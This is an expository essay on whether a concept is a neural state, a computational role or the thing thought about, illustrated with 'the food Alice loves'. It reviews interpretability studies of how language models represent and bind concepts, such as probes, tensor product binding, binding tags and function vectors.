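# Three accounts of what a concept is: neural state, computational role, and the thing thought about

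## The question, the example and the tests an answer must pass

In philosophy and cognitive science, a concept is a part of a thought, roughly as a word is a part of a sentence. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in other thoughts. Few people dispute this, but philosophers, psychologists and researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. When someone says that a person or a network has the concept "the food Alice loves", the word "concept" may refer to a state of the brain or network, the role that state plays in a computation, or the food itself.

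Theorists posit concepts to help explain several mental processes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists as categorization, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, explains how these processes are connected. A person who categorizes the thing on the lawn as a bird can use what she already knows about birds to infer that it may well fly off, and she can store what she learns about it with the rest of that knowledge.

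Concepts also explain how a person with a finite brain can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, repeat a calculation by the psychologist George Miller. If a speaker has on average ten words to choose from at each step, she can understand at least 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words. A human brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, so she cannot have stored the corresponding thoughts one by one. A stock of concepts and some rules for combining them would let her form new thoughts as needed. Concepts may also explain action. Sue reaches for the glass because she wants wine and believes that the glass contains wine, and it seems to matter that a concept of wine occurs in both the desire and the belief.

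Concepts have a different job in the theory of meaning, where they distinguish thoughts about the same thing. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, but a reader may accept that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did. Something other than the man must distinguish these two thoughts. Many philosophers have wanted it to be something that any number of people can grasp, which would rule out an event in one reader's head.

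The logician Gottlob Frege had already complained in *On Concept and Object* (1892) that the word "concept" is used in a sense that is "sometimes psychological, sometimes logical, and sometimes perhaps a confused mixture of both". He chose the logical use without calling the psychological one wrong, asked writers to keep to whichever they adopted, and accused his critic Benno Kerry of switching between the two. On Frege's usage, a concept is what a predicate such as "is a planet" stands for (he took it to be a kind of function), while a singular phrase that begins with "the" stands for an object. By that rule, "the food Alice loves" names a food, not a concept, and the concept is what "is a food Alice loves" stands for. Philosophers today mostly use the word more widely and would speak of the concept "the food Alice loves".

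Margolis and Laurence sort the current views into two frameworks. On the Psychological View, concepts are mental representations, and they make up beliefs and desires. On the Semantic View, concepts are abstract objects (the "senses" of the Fregean tradition), and they make up propositions, which people believe and which are true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the view that concepts are abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats. Glock (2009), in *Concepts*, lists other uses of the word in the history of philosophy, including universals, word meanings and neurophysiological processes.

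Margolis and Laurence argue against treating the dispute as verbal and using subscripts to resolve it, with concept₁ for mental representations and concept₂ for senses. They reply that one could dissolve the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists about goodness in the same way, by speaking of good₁ and good₂. Adding subscripts settles neither dispute, but this reply does not establish that the dispute about concepts has substance. For that, there must be jobs that the parties agree concepts should do, and that one candidate does better than another. We should therefore list those jobs before looking at the candidates.

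### The food Alice loves

Alice loves ramen and no other food. Ben loves pizza. Ramen is also the cheapest dish on the menu where they eat. Their friend Cara is unsure what Alice loves, and gives ramen a probability of 0.80, pizza 0.15 and salad 0.05. Dev is nearly certain and gives the same three foods 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so neither friend allows for a fourth food or for Alice loving no food at all. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, has read "Alice loves ramen. Ben loves pizza."

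As the model processes these sentences, its units take on numerical values, layer by layer. An activation vector is the list of values for a group of units at one point in the processing. For three units just after the word "ramen", it might be (0.2, −1.1, 0.7). In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers. The closest equivalent in Cara's brain is the pattern of firing rates across a population of neurons at a given moment.

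A vector of this kind may represent something. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, a blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that vehicles act on one another inside the system and eventually produce its output, while the content is the outside condition that makes sense of this causal chain. In the language model, the vehicle might be the vector above, and its content might be ramen, or perhaps that Alice loves ramen.

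Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work, has often blurred this distinction with the word "feature". The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but also that neurons recognise features such as dogs' heads, which puts them in the image. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but occasionally for directions in the network's activation space. The essay recommends asking separately what the model represents (dogs, or just fluffy things?) and which parts of the model represent it.

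More recent papers tend to reserve "feature" for something inside the network, but they differ on what. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply the word to single neurons, linear directions and components of circuits, all of which an experimenter can intervene on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature associated with a concept *c* as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of *c*. By this definition, features are vehicles. The definition also takes *c* as given, so a researcher must already have some idea of which concept she is looking for. The survey warns that the structure she finds may be only one of many in the model associated with that concept. If she finds a feature for "the food Alice loves", she has found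 a vehicle, and the claim that the vehicle *is* the concept needs a further argument.

We also need to distinguish two parts of content, referent and intension. The referent of an expression is the thing in the world that it picks out, and the referent of "the food Alice loves" is ramen. The intension is the rule that gives the referent in each possible situation. For "the food Alice loves", the rule gives ramen in the actual situation, salad in a situation where Alice loves only salad, and nothing in one where she loves no food. "The cheapest dish on the menu" also refers to ramen, but its intension is different. If the cook cut the price of pizza enough, this phrase would refer to pizza, while "the food Alice loves" would still refer to ramen.

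On the state account, the concept is a neural state, which in a network is an activation vector. On the role account, it is a computational role, which we can write as a function from inputs (what Cara has heard and seen) to probabilities (her 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05). On the reference account, it is the thing thought about, here ramen, or at least that thing determines which concept it is.

The three accounts do not exactly match the frameworks of Margolis and Laurence. The state account is a version of the Psychological View. The role account is close to the view of concepts as abilities, although, as Glock points out, someone who believes in mental representations can also hold that their roles give them their content. The reference account, like the Semantic View, places concepts outside the head, but it identifies the concept of ramen with a food rather than an abstract object.

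Philosophers usually test such accounts on single words like "dog" or "tree". A descriptive concept like "the food Alice loves" is harder, first because it has parts. An account of "dog" need only assign one vector, one role or one kind of animal to the whole concept. An account of "the food Alice loves" must also explain how the whole depends on "Alice", "loves" and "food", and why replacing Alice with Ben changes the food from ramen to pizza. This involves what cognitive scientists call binding, which means representing which items go together. If the model's state registered only that Alice, Ben, ramen and pizza had all been mentioned, it would not determine who loves which food.

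The referent is also less stable. The concept of a dog can be taken to be about the kind, which stays the same as individual dogs are born and die. But the food Alice loves is ramen this year and may be salad next year. A friend who misses the change has a false belief but does not seem to lose her concept. Alice might also stop loving any food, so that nothing fits the description, or come to love ramen and pizza equally, so that two foods fit a description meant for one.

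### What a concept is, when two are the same, and what it takes to have one

An account of concepts may say what a concept is identical with, what makes this concept and that one the same concept (its individuation), or what a thinker needs in order to have the concept (its possession). The same distinctions apply to tunes. One can say when two performances are of the same tune (same intervals and rhythm, in whatever key) without having a view on what sort of entity a tune is. And knowing a tune is plausibly an ability to hum or recognise it, but nobody infers that the tune itself is an ability.

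The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* treats these as separate tasks for a theory and adds that the way a theory handles one can make another harder. For instance, if concepts exist outside space and time, it is hard to see how anyone comes to possess them.

For Cara, the three claims might be that her concept is a pattern of activity in her cortex, that it is the same concept as Dev's because both are about ramen, and that she has it because she can reason about the food Alice loves. All three can be true together, even though the first, about identity, comes from the state account and the second, about individuation, comes from the reference account. On this view, the patterns in Cara's and Dev's heads are tokens of one type, as two printings of "ramen" are tokens of one word.

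If concepts are their referents, so that the concept "the food Alice loves" is ramen, then concepts differ exactly when their referents do. This claim about the identity of concepts therefore implies a claim about their individuation, but the individuation claim does not imply the identity claim. Someone may find it absurd that a noodle dish is a constituent of Cara's thoughts and still hold that her thought contains the concept it does because of its connection with that dish. An objection to the identity claim does not by itself refute the individuation claim.

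An account of concepts must say how finely to distinguish them. Margolis and Laurence quote Christopher Peacocke's criterion that two concepts are distinct if exchanging one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Everyone knows that the food Alice loves is the food Alice loves, but Dev may not know that it is the cheapest dish on the menu. By this criterion, "the food Alice loves" and "the cheapest dish on the menu" express different concepts, even though they pick out the same dish. The two also differ in intension, because in other possible situations they would pick out different dishes. Glock thinks that even intensions are too coarse, since every possible equilateral triangle is equiangular and yet the concepts differ. The Internet Encyclopedia treats that pair as controversial.

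*Having Concepts* (Fodor, 2004) sets out the sharpest disagreement about what it is to have a concept. It attacks "concept pragmatism", the view that to have a concept is to be able to sort the things that fall under it from those that do not, or to draw certain inferences, or both. Fodor holds instead that to have the concept "dog" is to be able to think about dogs as such. Suppose that dogs are Granny's favourite animals. Being able to think about Granny's favourite animals does not show that someone has the concept "dog", because she must be able to think about them as dogs. Conversely, if ramen is the food Alice loves, Ben can think about ramen, and order it, without ever having formed the concept "the food Alice loves".

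Sorting seems to be the wrong requirement for this example. A stranger who hears only that Alice loves exactly one food could not pick it out from a table of dishes, but he can wonder which food it is, and he needs the concept to do that. This is less of a problem for the pragmatist than it may seem, because Fodor's statement of the view requires sorting only for observational concepts, such as "red", and the stranger can still infer that if the food Alice loves is ramen, then Alice loves ramen.

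Shea uses "conception" for the body of information that a thinker uses to categorize and reason about something, and "concept" for the mental representation that gives access to that information. If he is right, the values 0.80 and 0.98 belong to two conceptions, and Cara and Dev may well share a concept. A role theorist who writes the concept as a function from inputs to probabilities puts at least some of this information into the concept itself, and has to say how much.

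### Six tests

The six tests below overlap with the jobs described earlier and with Fodor's five conditions on a theory of concepts, which he called not negotiable. Glock rejects much of Fodor's theory but accepts one of the conditions, that many people can share a concept. There is no official list of what a theory of concepts must do.

1. Sharing between thinkers: Cara and Dev can have the same concept although their probabilities differ.
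2. Error: if Cara concludes that the food Alice loves is pizza, she is wrong about the food Alice loves, and has not changed the subject.
3. Composition from parts: anyone who can think of the food Alice loves, and can think of Ben, can think of the food Ben loves.
4. Explanation of behaviour: the concept helps to explain why Dev orders ramen for Alice straight away while Cara asks her first.
5. Frege cases: Dev can want to order the food Alice loves and not want to order the cheapest dish on the menu, because he does not know that they are one dish.
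6. Concepts that pick out nothing: if Alice loved no food, Cara could still wonder what the food Alice loves is.

Some of these tests are firmer than others, and the test of sharing has stricter and looser versions. Glock takes sharing to be part of the ordinary notion of a concept, which historians rely on when they ask whether the Greek concept of *eudaimonia* is our concept of happiness. Shea mentions a weaker idea, that people need the same referent and some of the same relevant information to communicate successfully. An account that fails the strict version might pass this one.

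Like the pizza example, a case that Shea cites from the philosopher Tyler Burge supports the error test. In it, someone believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so we would naturally say that she has a false belief about arthritis. If a concept referred to whatever its owner was inclined to apply it to, she would have a true belief about some other ailment, and her doctor could not correct her.

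For composition, Shea gives Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Someone with the concepts "Anji", "Bryce" and "loves" can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. But it would be unfair to demand that everything people associate with Alice and with food add up to what they associate with the food Alice loves. The typical pet is something like a dog or a cat and the typical fish something like a salmon, but the typical pet fish is more like a goldfish, and no simple rule leads from the first two to the third. The referents plausibly do combine simply, since a pet fish is a pet and a fish.

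The tests favour opposing kinds of answer. The sharing and error tests favour something that Cara and Dev have in common and that does not change with their opinions, and ramen fits that description very well. The behaviour and Frege-case tests call for something that varies with how each of them thinks. Ramen is the same for both of them, so it cannot by itself explain why Cara asks and Dev does not.

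## Finding the concept as an activation vector

On the state account, a concept is something a researcher could in principle find by looking inside a head or a network. Nobody can record every neuron in Cara's brain, but anyone who has a language model's parameters can record all of its activations, change them and see what happens. The account is therefore easiest to test in networks, and a one-word concept such as "ramen" is the easiest to start with.

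### A vector for "ramen"

Suppose a researcher collects 200 sentences about ramen and 200 about other foods. She runs each sentence through the model and records the activation vector at the same point every time, say at the final full stop in the fifteenth layer. This gives her two sets of vectors, A₊ for the ramen sentences and A₋ for the rest. The simplest next step is to average each set and subtract:

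v = mean(A₊) − mean(A₋)

The result is a difference-of-means vector. It is the change in the activations that goes with ramen, on average.

She could also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes in an activation vector and puts out a verdict on whether the sentence was about ramen. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, defines one well-known kind, the concept activation vector. Training adjusts a vector v until

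σ(v · a) ≥ 0.5 for every a in A₊, and σ(v · a) < 0.5 for every a in A₋.

The dot product v · a is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the sentence is about ramen. Many probes also add a constant to v · a before applying σ.

The two methods can return different vectors. For example, if activations have only two entries, two ramen sentences might give (3, 1) and (5, 3) while two other sentences give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This vector detects ramen poorly because it uses only the first entry, which is 3 for one sentence of each kind. A probe with v = (1, −1) and a constant of −1 separates the two kinds, giving 1 for both ramen sentences and −1 for both of the others.

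But suppose the researcher wants to turn an activation without ramen into one with ramen. If she adds the difference of means, (2, 0), to (1, 1), she gets (3, 1), one of the ramen activations. If she adds the probe's vector instead, she gets (2, 0), which is unlike any activation in either set. In this example, the probe's vector is better for detecting the concept, but the difference of means is better for adding it to an activation. Someone who holds that the concept is a vector has to say which of the two it is or explain why the choice doesn't matter.

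The vector also depends on which concept is used as the contrast. Walker treats his vectors as relative, pointing from one concept to another. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and counted each digit as a concept. He then used his own method to fit a vector to pairs of activations on either side of the boundary between two digits. The vector from 6 to 0 was quite different from the vector from 7 to 0, while the vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 were similar. Likewise, contrasting ramen with pizza might give a different vector from contrasting it with chemistry.

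Walker says all such methods assume that a flat boundary can separate the activations of different concepts, and that the activations for one concept are alike enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning. His networks are small, so his results are weak evidence about which of his two methods is better. But the two methods did produce different vectors for the same two digits from the same data.

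### Testing whether the network uses the vector

A probe may detect information in the activations that doesn't affect the output, so researchers test whether the network uses a vector by intervening on the activations. To compute Walker's measure, they move each activation in A₊ a tiny distance along v, divide the change in the output score by that distance, and average the results. A stronger test is to replace one concept's vector with another's.

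Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used this stronger test on networks that they had trained from scratch. Each input began with three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network had to complete the second group in the same pattern. After "cup hat cup dog sun", for example, it should produce "dog". The researchers averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA inputs to get a vector e_A, and over many ABB inputs to get e_B. Then they took a fresh ABA input and changed the activation z at that token, in every layer at once:

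z ← z − e_A + e_B

If these vectors carry the pattern, the network should now answer "sun". Li and Webb's "flip rate" is the share of inputs on which the answer changes this way. It was close to 0% for networks trained on 200 examples and 100% for those trained on 100,000 or more.

The networks trained on 200 examples had not learned the task, so their failure is unsurprising. Li and Webb also varied how many tokens occurred only as A or only as B during training. At every level, the networks were nearly perfect on new inputs of the same kind. But the flip rate fell from 98% when no tokens had a fixed role to almost 0% when all of them did, since those networks could solve the task by learning each token's usual role. A network can therefore give the right answers without having the expected vector. With a small vocabulary, the difference did show up in behaviour when Li and Webb swapped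 the tokens' roles, because the networks that had relied on fixed roles then failed.

### Why a vector might be the concept

Interventions of this kind provide much of the support for the state account. We want concepts to explain why Dev orders ramen for Alice straight away, and explanations of behaviour usually cite causes. A pattern of neural activity can make an arm move, but it is less obvious how an abstract rule or a dish that is still in the kitchen could do so.

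Vectors can be more or less similar to each other, as concepts seem to be. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024), a review in cognitive science, traces this idea to the psychologist Roger Shepard. He placed items as points in a space so that the distances between them matched people's judgments of similarity. When he did this with colours, the points formed the colour wheel. The same approach can account for typicality effects. People are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and a model can reflect this by placing the vector for "robin" closer to the one for "bird". People also show typicality effects with "even number", although it has a strict definition.

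Differences between vectors can also represent relations. One can complete the analogy "A is to B as C is to what?" by computing C + (B − A) and finding the word with the nearest vector. In some models that learn a vector for each word, adding the difference between "cars" and "car" to "apple" gives a vector close to "apples". Piantadosi and colleagues concede that this method has known flaws and that other geometric comparisons fit people's analogies better.

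Their discussion of ad hoc concepts is the most relevant to our example. People form these concepts for a particular occasion. One example is presents for someone who has just published a book. People quickly agree on how well various objects fit such a description, although they have no stored list. "The food Alice loves" is also an ad hoc concept. A language model maps long phrases into the same space as single words, so they argue that the whole phrase becomes another vector, which can be used in the same way as a word's.

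Piantadosi and colleagues hold a more complicated view than the simple state account that the title of their review suggests. They say that a vector has no meaning in isolation and gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, which includes its distances from other vectors. They compare this to the way a computer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers (a, b). The number a is the numerator only because the program adds pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), and a different rule would make the same pair mean something else. They also describe concepts at the level of algorithms, and say that the entries of a vector may not correspond directly to neurons. So on their view the concept is a vector, but its role makes it the concept of ramen, and it may not be a neural state in the strict sense.

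### Who loves what

Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that vectors can carry structure, which critics of neural networks had long doubted. The doubt is easy to see with our two friends. A common assumption in interpretability research is the linear representation hypothesis. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, state one version of it: each concept cᵢ has a vector e(cᵢ), and the network's overall representation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that are present. For "Alice loves ramen. Ben loves pizza.", leaving out the verb, this would be

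e(Alice) + e(ramen) + e(Ben) + e(pizza).

If instead Alice loves pizza and Ben loves ramen, the sum is the same, because it adds the same four terms in a different order. A network that kept only this sum could not recover what Alice loves, however long its vectors were.

A network could avoid the problem by giving each pair its own vector, one for Alice-with-ramen and another for Alice-with-pizza. For a hundred people and a hundred foods, it would need 10,000 vectors instead of 200, and it would have to learn a hundred more for each new person. It would also do badly on the composition test.

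The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better repair in 1987, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In our case, the fillers are the foods, and the roles are being what Alice loves and being what Ben loves. Take the vectors a = (1, 0) for Alice's role and b = (0, 1) for Ben's. The foods have a separate space, with r = (1, 0) for ramen and p = (0, 1) for pizza. To bind Alice to ramen, form the outer product a rᵀ, a table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of a times the j-th entry of r. Then add the tables for the two pairs:

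M = a rᵀ + b pᵀ

The table a rᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and b pᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so M has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). To find what Alice loves, we multiply each row of M by the corresponding entry of a and add the results, which gives 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), the vector for ramen. The same calculation with b gives (0, 1), the vector for pizza.

In the swapped story, the table is a pᵀ + b rᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Querying it with a now gives (0, 1), which is pizza. The two stories had the same sum before, but they have different tables, and the system needs only one vector for each person and one for each food. The table can also be queried by food. In the original story, multiplying M by r gives a, the person who loves ramen.

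The vectors for Alice and Ben don't have to be at right angles. Suppose that b is (0.6, 0.8), because the network represents the two friends as somewhat alike. Querying with a then gives (1, 0.6), which is ramen mixed with some pizza. But the vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 when multiplied with a and 0 when multiplied with b, so querying M with it gives exactly (1, 0), which is ramen alone. Such a query exists for every role as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others'.

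The table can also hold Cara's uncertainty. If we give the food space a third dimension for salad, with vector s, we can bind Alice to the mixture 0.80r + 0.15p + 0.05s, and the query will return these three probabilities. McCoy and colleagues mention that the mathematics allows weighted mixtures, but their experiments did not use them.

One drawback is size. If both vectors have 5,000 entries, the table has 25 million. Other schemes keep the result short. Piantadosi and colleagues describe one that binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adds up the results for all the pairs, and answers a query by dividing. The answer contains some noise, but with long random vectors the noise doesn't resemble anything else the system has stored. However, they note that random vectors don't capture the similarities that made vectors attractive in the first place.

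### Do networks bind in this way?

The worked example shows that vectors can represent who loves what. It does not show that trained networks do it like this, since nobody builds outer products of this kind into an ordinary language model. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the structure arises anyway, in a paper of August 2026. Their method, which they call DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the fillers and roles in a given kind of input. They then take the equation

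W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + c,

where fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the outer product of a filler and its role, W stretches and rotates the sum into a vector of the right size, and c is a constant. They fit the vectors, W and c so that the equation's output comes as close as possible to the network's own activations. Finally, they put the equation's output into the network in place of those activations and check whether it still gives the right answer.

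The first experiments used small networks that reverse a list of letters. The equation could replace the network's encoding almost perfectly when each letter's role gave its position from both ends of the list. Accuracy was 99.98% in the worst of ten training runs. The method did badly when every letter had the same role, which amounts to plain addition. Plain addition did work well for networks that sort letters into alphabetical order, which is a good control because the original order of the letters doesn't matter for sorting.

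McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. In all 25 layers that they analysed, they replaced the model's activations for the input, except for wording that was the same in every example. With roles that fitted the task, the model remained almost as accurate as before, and the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. These roles assigned several fillers to each token, covering the token itself and everything before it.

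They then edited single pairs. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model continued as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Moving an adjective this way worked in 98% of cases, and the average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. The task closest to ours is in code, where the variables x and y each hold a list, much as Alice and Ben each have a food. Editing which variable a function applied to worked 96% of the time.

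The researchers left some pairs out when they fitted the equation, to test whether the network has a separate vector for each pair and the equation had just learned them all. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the pairs were separate items, the equation would do no better than chance at matching the leftover words with the empty places, and with n missing pairs a random match is right once in n! times (once in six for three pairs). For GPT-OSS, the equation did much better than that on every task except arithmetic. I think this is the paper's strongest evidence that roles and fillers combine systematically.

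The evidence has limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters have to supply the roles, and a successful fit does not show that the network uses those roles and no others. For example, letter positions counted from both ends would also fit a network that used only positions from the left. The method also does not show that the network computes outer products as an intermediate step. Several other binding schemes, including entry-by-entry multiplication, are special cases of the same equation, so the results don't distinguish between them. The inputs were also short and followed templates. We can say that the activations are close to ones with this structure and that editing them accordingly has the expected effects, but not that we have found the table M in the model.

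Another result counts against the idea that each thought has its own vector. Changing the vectors at a word was usually enough to edit the word's identity. Editing its role required changing the vectors at many other tokens too, or accuracy dropped substantially. Information about who does what seems to be spread over the whole sentence.

### How a language model answers "What does Alice love?"

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a shared tag to the vectors of items that go together. In our example, the vectors at "Alice" and "ramen" would both contain a tag for the first pair, and those at "Ben" and "pizza" a tag for the second. The tag doesn't depend on what the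 paired items are. To answer a question about Alice, the model would use her tag to find the food with the same tag.

To test this, they averaged the activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first country. Since different countries come up in each position, the countries cancel out of this difference of means, leaving the difference between the tags. They added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second. In LLaMA-30B, a model by Meta, accuracy on the two questions, scored by the original pairing, fell from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, as expected if the two people had exchanged countries. When they also exchanged the people's tags, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

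Addition works here, although it failed above, because the model keeps a separate vector for each token. If the model added all these vectors into one, each tag would occur twice in the total no matter who loved what, so the tags would no longer show which items go together. The model represents the pairing through a match between two vectors in different places, and neither vector contains the pairing by itself.

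Li and Webb have since found the same kind of tag in small networks that learned a similar task from scratch. Swapping the tags changed the answer in 100% of cases when any token could be an entity or an attribute in training, and in 44% when every token had a fixed role. A plain network without attention, which language models use to pass information between tokens, also reached 100%. This suggests such tags depend more on the training data than on the architecture.

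With two or three pairs, a tag for "first" or "second" is enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked what happens with more. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on up to ten tasks with the form of our example. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find what Ann loves:

- by position: it registers that Ann is in, say, the second pair, and takes the food from the second pair;
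- lexically: it takes the food from the pair that contains "Ann";
- reflexively: it already has a pointer to the particular food word, and follows that pointer.

On an ordinary question, all three lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers ran the model on two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation vector at the last token of the question, just before the layer in which the model retrieves the answer, from the second run into the first. The model's new answer to the first question depends on what that vector contains.

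| What the transplanted vector contains | Answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

When the text contained twenty pairs or larger groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many other answers came from a group close to the right position. There the models also used the name or the pointer, depending on word order. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "ale" can contain information about Ann, but the vector at the earlier word "Ann" can't contain information about ale. The models mostly used the name when the answer came last in its group, as with "What does Ann love?", and the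 pointer when it came first, as with "Who loves ale?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined position, name and pointer in one formula. Position contributes a bell curve centred on the indicated pair, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. The name and the pointer each contribute a sharp peak at a single pair. They fitted the formula to one of the Gemma models and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities after transplants, on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that put all the probability on the indicated position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from spreading it evenly over all the pairs. Removing the name from the formula lowered the score to 0.75 for questions about the last item in a group of three, but hardly changed it for questions about the first item.

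The table does not show whether the "pointer" is simply the answer, already retrieved. To check, the researchers used a donor text in which the answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the receiving text. If the transplanted vector contained the answer, the model should output "cod" anyway. It did not, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. So at the earlier layer the model has only a pointer to the answer, and by the next layer it has retrieved the answer.

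### Which of these vectors is the concept?

We now have at least four candidates for the concept "the food Alice loves" in a language model: the stored pairing of Alice with ramen, the query, the pointer, and the retrieved vector for ramen. Experimenters can change the model's answer by changing any of them, so we can't tell which one is the concept by testing whether it affects the answer.

The stored pairing seems to be the wrong kind of thing to be a concept, because it corresponds to a whole thought, that Alice loves ramen, and a concept is supposed to be part of a thought. The stranger who knows only that Alice loves exactly one food has the concept without the pairing. The pairing also changes when Alice's tastes do. And if Feng and Steinhardt are right about the tags, the pairing is a match between vectors at two different tokens, so there is no single vector to identify with the concept.

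The retrieved vector has the opposite fault. It is the vector for "ramen", or close to it, and it need not contain anything about Alice. The model could have retrieved the same vector when asked about the cheapest dish on the menu. If this vector were the concept, "the food Alice loves" and "ramen" would be the same concept for anyone who knew the answer. The pointer has much the same problem because it leads to a particular word in the text. I expect a question about the cheapest dish would produce a similar pointer to "ramen", but *Mixing Mechanisms* did not test this.

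The query looks like the best candidate for the concept. It is the same whether Alice loves ramen or pizza, and the stranger can have it before he knows the answer. Replacing Alice's vector with Ben's gives the query for the food Ben loves, as the composition test requires. But the query a is too simple to be the whole concept, because M stores only what people love. If Alice also hates salad, we could bind three vectors at a time and store a ⊗ l ⊗ r + a ⊗ h ⊗ s, with l for loving, h for hating and s for salad. The query for what Alice loves is then a ⊗ l, and if she loves Ben as well as ramen, it needs another part for "food".

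Nobody in the work above has isolated a vector of this richer kind. In the example from *Mixing Mechanisms*, every sentence uses the verb "loves", so the transplants cannot show whether the vector that contains the name also contains the relation. The query is also short-lived. In the smallest Gemma model, the information needed to find the answer builds up at the last token over layers 16 to 18, and no such vector exists before someone asks the question. A defender of the state account can accept this and say that the model has the concept because it can form the query, and uses the concept when it does. But then having the concept is an ability, not a state we could find by recording activations at one moment.

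We also need to explain what makes a vector the query for Alice's food. In the worked example, a and r are both (1, 0), so the same two numbers stand for Alice when the system uses them to query M and for ramen when M returns them.

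## What it costs to identify the concept with a vector

No single vector in a network neatly fits "the food Alice loves". Even when researchers look for the vector of a simpler concept, they tend to find several, and which one they should call the concept depends on what they expect a concept to do.

### Two vectors for "opposite"

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looked for vectors for seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and past tenses, in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new word for the model to apply it to. The prompts used open questions in English, open questions in French, or multiple-choice questions in English. If a model has one concept of opposites, we might expect to find the same vector for it in all three formats.

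The researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. To build a function vector, they looked for heads that affect the answer. They gave the model a scrambled prompt in which "house" goes with "cold" and "eagle" goes with "small", followed by the word "clean". Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on proper prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of "dirty". The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

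To build what they call a concept vector, they chose the heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format, and added up those outputs. They ignored the heads' effects on the answer. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. In the largest Llama model, the lists of the twenty best heads had none in common, and the lists of the hundred best shared six.

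Function vectors depended heavily on the question format. Two function vectors for opposites were nearly at right angles if one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, though they kept some trace of the format.

The difference matters when researchers add the vectors to the model's activations. In one example, the prompt contained pairs of opposites, then English words with their French translations, then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

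| Examples used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The token "su" begins a French opposite of "salty", and the bracket opens a multiple-choice answer such as "(a)".

A defender of the state account could say that the model's concept of opposites is the concept vector, since that vector is much the same in every format. But she would lose much of the causal explanation that made vectors attractive. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors did in the format they were taken from, and concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. If she chooses function vectors instead, she keeps the causal explanation, but the model then has one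 concept of opposites for open questions and another for multiple choice.

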